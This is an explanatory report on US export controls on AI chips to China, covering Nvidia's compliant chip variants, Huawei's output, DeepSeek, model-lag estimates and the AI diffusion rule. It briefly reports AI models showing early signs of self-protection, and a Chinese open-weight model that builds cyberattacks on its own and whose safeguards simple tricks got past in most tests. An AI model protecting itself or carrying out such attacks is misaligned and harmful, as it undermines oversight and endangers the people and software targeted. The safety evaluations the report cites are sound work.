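Nvidia quickly found a legal way to keep selling to China. In August 2022 it had disclosed that the new restrictions put about $400 million of quarterly sales there at risk (Fortune, 2023). By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower link. A distributor's specifications showed a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

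Nvidia treated the H100 the same way. According to TechPowerUp, the Chinese version, the H800, had a link speed of 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the equivalent H100 card. A slower link makes large training runs less efficient because chips spend more time waiting for data. But each H800 still calculated as fast as an H100 on ordinary AI work, and engineers could organise training runs so that chips exchanged less data.

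BIS had limited the feature that Nvidia could most easily reduce. A year later, it acknowledged that chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The workaround was lawful and Nvidia had announced it openly, so BIS could stop it only by changing the rule, not through better enforcement.

### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed condition and kept the total processing performance limit of 4,800. A chip with the A800's or H800's computing power now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that a second measure, performance density, would prevent future workarounds.

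Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have cut a powerful design into smaller chips, each below the TPP limit, and sold more of them. The H100's processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres:

15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

If Nvidia divided that processor into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,950, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600, so all four would need one. Nvidia would have to divide the processor into ten to get each chip below 1,600, and the customer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

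BIS created a notification system for data-centre chips somewhat below these limits. An exporter had to tell BIS about a planned sale to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. In practice, this range began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below even the notification limits. It kept the H100's large processor but disabled much of its computing capacity. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. The table compares the H20 with the earlier chips, using Nvidia's figures for the standard server versions.

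| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule | Licence needed for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is much weaker for training. But BIS no longer limited link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. BIS had not limited memory speed either, and the H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. The H20 was a good product for running finished models, where memory is often the bottleneck.

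Chip designers can use any published limit to work out how much performance they can sell. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tried to discourage this by warning that if a company redesigned a chip to stay just within the limit, she would control it the very next day. But her department did not restrict the H20 before Biden's term ended, and the Trump administration did so in April 2025.

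In the October 2023 rule, BIS also gave a new reason for the controls. It said that frontier AI models themselves could help design weapons, direct unmanned combat systems and carry out cyberattacks. This brought the official case closer to the concerns of AI-safety researchers, although BIS was still writing about China's armed forces. The accompanying announcement described the policy as focused on military applications and did not mention Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead.

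### High-bandwidth memory

By late 2024, Chinese designers could not legally have advanced AI chips made in Taiwan. The main gap in the controls was that they could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory and attach it to processors made in China. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on this memory, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies.

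The memory limit is again set as a density. A licence is required for memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The limit covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production, most of which came from South Korea, so BIS again relied on the foreign direct product rule.

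The new limit applied to memory sold separately but not to memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China with memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy for its own chips. This arrangement made more sense as a way to stop China from building a rival to Nvidia than as a way to limit the computing power available to China's military.

### Whether the controls would help China's chipmakers

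Allen wrote his 2022 analysis partly to answer critics who thought the controls would backfire. Nvidia then had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, by one estimate he cites. Chinese designers could not match its products or attract enough customers to fund the development of better ones. The critics said that if Washington removed Nvidia from the market, its revenue would go to those designers, who would use it to improve their chips. Chinese customers would also have a reason to replace CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers used.

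Allen agreed that a ban on chip sales alone would have helped Chinese competitors. He thought the other restrictions solved the problem, because a Chinese designer with new customers would still need American software to design its chips and a factory to make them. His answer depended on the manufacturing controls. If Chinese factories could produce competitive chips in large numbers despite them, the critics' argument would apply again.

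He also identified several weaknesses. The 2022 rule didn't apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which could buy more chips than they needed and smuggle the surplus into China. BIS had too few staff for its new work. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was not on the Entity List, and other countries that made chip equipment had not agreed to similar limits. The government soon dealt with some of these problems. BIS listed Cambricon in December 2022 and introduced the headquarters test in 2023. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own equipment controls in March 2023. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* puts the combined share of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan in global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment at nearly 90%.

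Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the critics' argument in May 2023, telling the Financial Times that if Chinese companies couldn't buy American chips, they would build their own. Two months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked the administration not to add restrictions until it had studied the effects with the industry and outside experts.

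BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. Some companies complained that only a few specialists could understand it, and that other companies would give up legal sales to be safe. Universities worried about recruiting Chinese students. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS simplified parts of the rule and clarified that the restrictions on US persons did not cover published research. But it rejected the idea that it should have waited, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Allen had already noticed these buyers purchasing far more equipment than demand seemed to justify.

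The companies' predictions about lost revenue proved wrong in the short term. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion in 2023 as demand for AI chips grew outside China. The companies' prediction about Chinese competitors was longer-term, and by the end of 2024 there was too little evidence to judge it.

### Beijing's response

Chinese officials said the controls were meant to contain China. The foreign ministry accused Washington in October 2022 of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies, and China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping spoke of "containment" by Western countries led by the United States. State media had made similar accusations. In an opinion article for CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, Lamb (2022) wrote that the Biden administration's October 2022 National Security Strategy showed a "Cold War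 mentality".

Americans' own statements gave the accusation some support. Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead, and Allen, who favoured the policy, had described it as "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. Allen later put it more mildly, agreeing in an interview with The Wire China that the aim had been to limit China's future capacity, not to cripple it at once. That distinction may have done little to reassure a Chinese government that was planning decades ahead.

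China's first countermeasures were narrow. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, the American memory-chip maker, citing security risks. In July it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and other electronics, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared equipment. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, so it could use licences to restrict supply, much as the United States had restricted access to chip technology. China announced similar controls on graphite, a battery material, within days of the October 2023 rule.

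China reacted faster and more harshly in December 2024. A day after BIS announced its memory controls, China banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also banned sales of products with both civilian and military uses to American military users. In November 2025, China suspended the minerals ban for a year as part of a trade truce.

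Judging by the timing, American controls almost certainly prompted at least some of these measures, and each round was more severe than the one before. This supports the critics' prediction of retaliation. Contact over safety continued for at least part of this period, including talks between the two governments on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

### Where AI-safety writers stood

People who worried about advanced AI disagreed about the policy. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues saw chips as a useful point of control but had doubts about restricting whole countries. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead that it could partly use to work on safety. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should develop AI quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips.

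Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, replied to Amodei that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He thought that if nobody knew how to control a superhuman AI, it would make little difference which side built one first. Someone could accept this objection to racing and still want to keep chips from China. But it undermines the main safety argument for a lead, that the leader will use the extra time to be careful. None of the three chip rules required American companies to use the time that way.

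Security analysts were less interested in slowing down. In December 2024 the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a defence think tank, compared AI models to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and noted that the newest models showed early signs of acting strategically and protecting themselves. The institute wanted the West to cut off China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the best AI hardware and cripple their ability to make their own, whereas a safety researcher might have treated those signs as a reason for every country to be more careful.

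### What the change of administration settled

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration abandoned Biden's worldwide diffusion rule but kept the main restrictions of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Even when it decided to allow sales of the H200 to China, it kept the licence requirement and changed only how BIS judged applications. Both parties had now accepted that the government should decide which AI chips China could buy.

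The argument shifted to how strict the controls should be. Nvidia wanted permission to sell stronger chips, while supporters of the controls in Congress wanted to close more gaps. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four of their bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, which covers rented computing power, and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. Officials made a political decision to keep the controls, without agreeing on whether the first three rules had slowed China's AI developers.

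## DeepSeek and whether the controls slowed China

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download its weights. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

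By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the best AI chips out of China. Critics took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less. Supporters thought DeepSeek would do even more with unrestricted chips, so the government should tighten the rules. To judge between these views, it helps to know how many chips DeepSeek had and what has happened to Chinese models and compute since.

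### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it had released in December 2024. In its technical report on V3, the company wrote that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's slower-linked version of the H100 for China. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.58 million

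A run of that size takes about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek later reported in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000.

The $5.58 million and the billions that American companies were spending on AI cover different things, though many people compared them. Bank of America analysts called DeepSeek's number misleading because it left out research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had listed much the same exclusions in its own report. The $5.58 million is a rental price for the final run, so it also leaves out the cost of owning enough chips to do the research. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion, or about 180 times the cost of the final run.

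### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

The $1 billion is an estimate by Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published nine days after R1 appeared. Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by a factor of about four each year as methods improve. The leading American models were about a year old, so an equally good one should have cost three to four times less. V3 was somewhat weaker than they were, which he treated as worth another factor of two:

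4 × 2 = 8

An eightfold saving would therefore have been normal. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek's figure was at best in line with the trend. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. In test scores collected by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, V3 almost matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

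His case for the controls starts with the claim that companies use such savings to train stronger models, so better methods make each chip more valuable. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought American companies would have those chips, but China would get them only if the controls failed to block them. Smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips, he argued, but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

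On this view R1 was a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000, and the major American companies had only two to three times as many. DeepSeek's chips included H800s, probably bought before BIS banned them, and H20s, which were still legal. They also included H100s, which DeepSeek could only have obtained through smuggling, although Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

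Others gave scarcity more of the credit. SemiAnalysis wrote that constraints had led Chinese companies to adapt, for example by processing many users' requests in one large batch. In a later paper, DeepSeek's engineers said they had avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips because the H800's slow link, a result of the 2022 rule, made it inefficient.

But the two techniques that Amodei singled out save money on any chip. One shrinks the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that a model keeps while it writes. The other, called mixture of experts, sends each piece of text through only a small part of the model, so that V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek would have had good reason to develop both even with unrestricted access to chips. The controls probably shaped some of its engineering without causing most of it. They also hindered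 the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Most people in this argument had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which gives away the kind of product Anthropic sells, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* interpreted Amodei's position as asking everyone to live under all-powerful American AI instead of Chinese AI. Nvidia, which had warned that the controls would help Chinese competitors, was losing sales because of the controls. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry.

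Amodei made two predictions that outsiders can now check. He expected the gap in compute to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. He also expected several companies to be able to match each other's reasoning models only briefly, until the leaders spent much more on training them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap in models compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so these estimates also roughly indicate how far China is behind, unless its companies have stronger models they keep private.

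In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many tests on a scale that stays the same over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

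By the same measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out. That was a longer lag than Kimi K3.1 Pro's, though R1 shook the markets and caused much more alarm. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December 2026, so the lag depends a lot on which companies choose to publish their weights.

Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found an average gap of four months on its general index in early 2026, which it calculated was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a much longer lag on tests with secret questions than on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make a model look better than it is.

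Cyberattack skills matter more for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index of these skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models, including the earlier GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 solved about as many of the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

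| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

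This evidence does not show that the gap has widened quickly since R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking for most of 2025 and a shorter one a year later. However, *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Overall, Chinese companies have kept up better than Amodei expected.

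### How much compute China has

His prediction about compute has held up better. China publishes no count of its AI chips, so researchers have to estimate it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, because the heat a building can remove limits the electricity its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour suggested that some of these buildings were running.

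They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 8,000 older ones. On paper a 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100s

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Even at the top of the range, it would have about 12%.

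A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about two countries' total compute, because each country can spread its chips over many buildings. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. But the gap is also large nationally. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

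These figures count chips by location, so they leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate from the South China Morning Post that rented foreign compute gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and could give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the November 2026 US rule on rented computing power. The true amount is very uncertain because cloud companies don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that, to its author's knowledge, they don't give it to the US government either.

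### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

China's other main way to get more compute is to make its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its main product for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh as many as Nvidia's newer B300. In H100 equivalents, Huawei will produce about 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million:

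880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 4%

Even this depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for that year shows where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make in quantity |
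| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The stockpile may also help explain why Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is so much higher than the 200,000 to 300,000 chips McGuire cited in his Council on Foreign Relations analysis. Both identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

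Huawei also loses chips to manufacturing defects. If defects fall at random on a sheet of silicon, the share of processors without any (the yield) drops quickly as each processor gets larger:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Suppose, for illustration, that a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 26% of processor dies measuring 6.65 square centimetres, the size of the two in each 910C, would work, compared with about 45% of dies measuring 4 square centimetres, the size in the 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies when it began to rely more on SMIC, whose older production process makes working chips harder to produce.

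Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It sells a system that joins 384 and plans one that joins 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72. The chips in a system that large can't all communicate at full speed, so it works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

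Models are easier to run on these chips than to train. The 950DT moves data to and from memory about as fast as the H100, which matters more for running models than for training them. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and gains from their spread, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run several popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. According to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is planning an Ascend data centre of about a gigawatt, more than three times the size of Horinger.

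Other Chinese designers are improving too. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX has published results in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures. The company produced these results itself and chose the measures. All these companies also compete with Huawei for scarce memory, and a faster design doesn't solve that shortage. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China so far exceeds supply.

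### How both gaps can be true

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted this combination of Chinese models close to American ones and a large American lead in compute. Both can be true because the compute gap is measured as a ratio and the model gap in time, and when progress is fast, a large compute ratio translates into a short lag between models.

A rough calculation shows how. Frontier training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. If better methods also make each operation go four times as far, as Amodei guessed, the effective compute behind the best models grows about 17-fold a year. If a developer knows the same methods but has less compute, its lag is:

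lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(17)

| Compute gap | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 7 months |
| 7 times | 8 months |
| 14 times | 11 months |

Even a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be less than a year behind. Chinese companies trail by three to seven months on most tests, which corresponds to a two- to fivefold difference in compute. They are therefore closer to the leader than national or single-site compute figures would predict, but only by a few months.

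Several things could account for those months. A company can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and estimates of compute inside China miss some of these. It can also use distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less compute because the leader has already worked out what a good answer looks like. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had found signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on such reports. Distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leader than for getting ahead, and chip export licensing does not prevent it.

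A company also needs far fewer chips to train one good model than to serve it to the public. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It published the model's weights, which let companies with more chips run the model instead. The shortage would not have shown up in a test score, but it limited how many customers Moonshot could serve and how much it could earn.

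Shortages like this are the best evidence that the controls have reduced China's compute, because they show that Chinese companies would have used more chips than they could get. The controls can't account for the whole gap in compute between Chinese and American companies, because the American companies also had far more money to spend. The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to see. If the controls halved the compute that a leading Chinese company could use for training, the formula gives a delay of about three months. Nobody knows how much they actually reduced it, but the reduction would have to be very large to cause a delay of more than a year.

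### Whether the controls caused China's chip drive

China began building its own chip industry years before the US restricted AI chip sales to the whole country, which weakens the strong version of critics' claim that the controls pushed it to do so. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before BIS imposed the first countrywide restrictions on AI chips. China might have been reacting to earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei, but those can't explain a policy that began in 2014. Beijing also later refused H200s that Washington was willing to license, which suggests that it wants its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

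The controls could still have sped up a drive that was already under way. To measure that, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies made more chips after 2022, but that isn't enough evidence, because the worldwide AI boom that began at about the same time would have increased demand anyway.

One way to study the controls' effects is to compare Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar ones that are not. This can show how a listing affects a company's patents, sales or research. It can't measure the effect of the 2022 controls as a whole, because they applied to every company in China at once, leaving none for comparison. Listings can also affect the unlisted companies, which may win customers that the listed ones lose or share in the same subsidies. Another approach is to compare the chip industry with other industries that Beijing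 supports and Washington doesn't restrict, but the AI boom affected chips much more than the others.

In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a comparison of this kind for American companies. Suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls lost business and market value relative to other suppliers, and did not quickly replace those customers. This is good evidence of the cost to American sellers, but it can't show whether the controls made Chinese companies more innovative.

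The controls could plausibly make Huawei's Ascend chips more attractive to Chinese developers, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which the controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend, the developers find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them. That should make the next developer more willing to use Ascend. The loop is at an early stage, and Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after the failed R2 run is consistent with that expectation.

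The controls also work against the loop, because the limits on memory and manufacturing equipment keep Huawei from making enough chips to sell. Four years later, Allen's prediction that the equipment limits would hold back Chinese competitors looks right about how many chips they can make, but weaker on software and design. Chinese companies need customers and practice more than machines in those areas, and the controls have given them both.

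### What a few months mean for misuse

The lag in open-weight models determines how long a small group must wait if it would download a model instead of training one. AISI treats that wait as time for defenders to prepare, much like the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos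 Preview in every respect. But defenders had only about four months before anyone could download a model with the same kind of ability.

Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

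The figures above suggest that chip controls have delayed models like these by some months, if at all. A longer delay would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their weights, but the chip shortage gives them a reason to continue, since others can then run the models for them. Misuse also requires less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

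## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

Until January 2025, the United States controlled AI chips mainly by requiring a licence to send them to listed countries. The list began with China and expanded in 2023 to include other embargoed countries and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. A company elsewhere could buy any number of chips unless its headquarters or parent was in an embargoed country. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for the countries and companies that BIS trusted most.

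BIS was worried about what happened to chips outside China, and cited press reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion about the new rule, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it was for American companies, but a lot was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

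### Two aims in one rule

In the rule's preamble, BIS said it wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to have companies build the largest chip clusters in the United States or in countries with little risk of diversion or misuse. Both aims depended on the premise that a government can influence who makes advanced models by controlling where the chips go.

BIS had written about the Chinese state in 2022, and in the diffusion rule it also wrote about small groups. It cited American intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and it warned that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could keep the model's abilities permanently. It justified limits on building the largest clusters abroad by arguing that national security required the United States to stay ahead in the AI industry. But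 it accepted that American developers would need some large clusters in other countries, and that foreign companies might find good uses for AI that American ones would miss.

The two aims call for the same policy when someone might smuggle chips to China or steal a model, but different policies when the buyer is neither hostile nor careless. A quota on chip exports to Switzerland, for example, does little to keep models from terrorists unless a cluster there is easier to steal from than one in the United States. BIS argued that every export, even to an ally, adds some risk of theft. It also hoped that slower diffusion would give experts time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread. This resembles the argument that a lead over China gives developers time for safety work, but the rule's conditions dealt only with theft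 and diversion. Like the earlier chip rules, it didn't require American developers to spend the extra time on safety.

### Caps for the middle group

BIS gave 18 allies almost unrestricted access to AI chips: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A company based in one of these countries could receive chips there without a licence if it certified that it wouldn't pass them on to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train the largest models. BIS kept its existing restrictions on China and the other embargoed countries.

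All remaining countries formed a middle group, with several ways to get chips. The table converts the limits into H100s, at 15,800 TPP each.

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved operator from a middle-group country | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
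| Approved operator from the US or an allied country | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company's size |

BIS would presume approval for ordinary licence applications until a country had used up its quota, then refuse them. It could double the quota if the country's government promised to protect the chips. Chips owned by approved operators from the middle group didn't count towards the quota, and several such operators could work in one country. BIS set these operators' limits about a year behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need. An American company with approved status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

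Approved operators had to account for their chips twice a year, let BIS inspect their sites, and protect their buildings and computers well enough to prevent the theft of model weights, according to Lennart Heim, who studied compute policy at the RAND Corporation and explained the rule on ChinaTalk. Heim called the last requirement unprecedented. He also described a way to check that chips had not moved, by measuring how long they take to answer a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

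### The first control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. BIS used training compute as its measure because it roughly predicts what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures if researchers found them. BIS saw no point in controlling smaller models because they were already on computers around the world.

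Companies based in the United States or an allied country could have stored controlled weights in the middle group of countries if they met the security conditions. BIS would have presumed denial for most other exports, because a thief who copies the weights once can send them anywhere. BIS also applied the control to models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US export law. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. The customer could still have used the model over the internet, since BIS put no new limits on such access.

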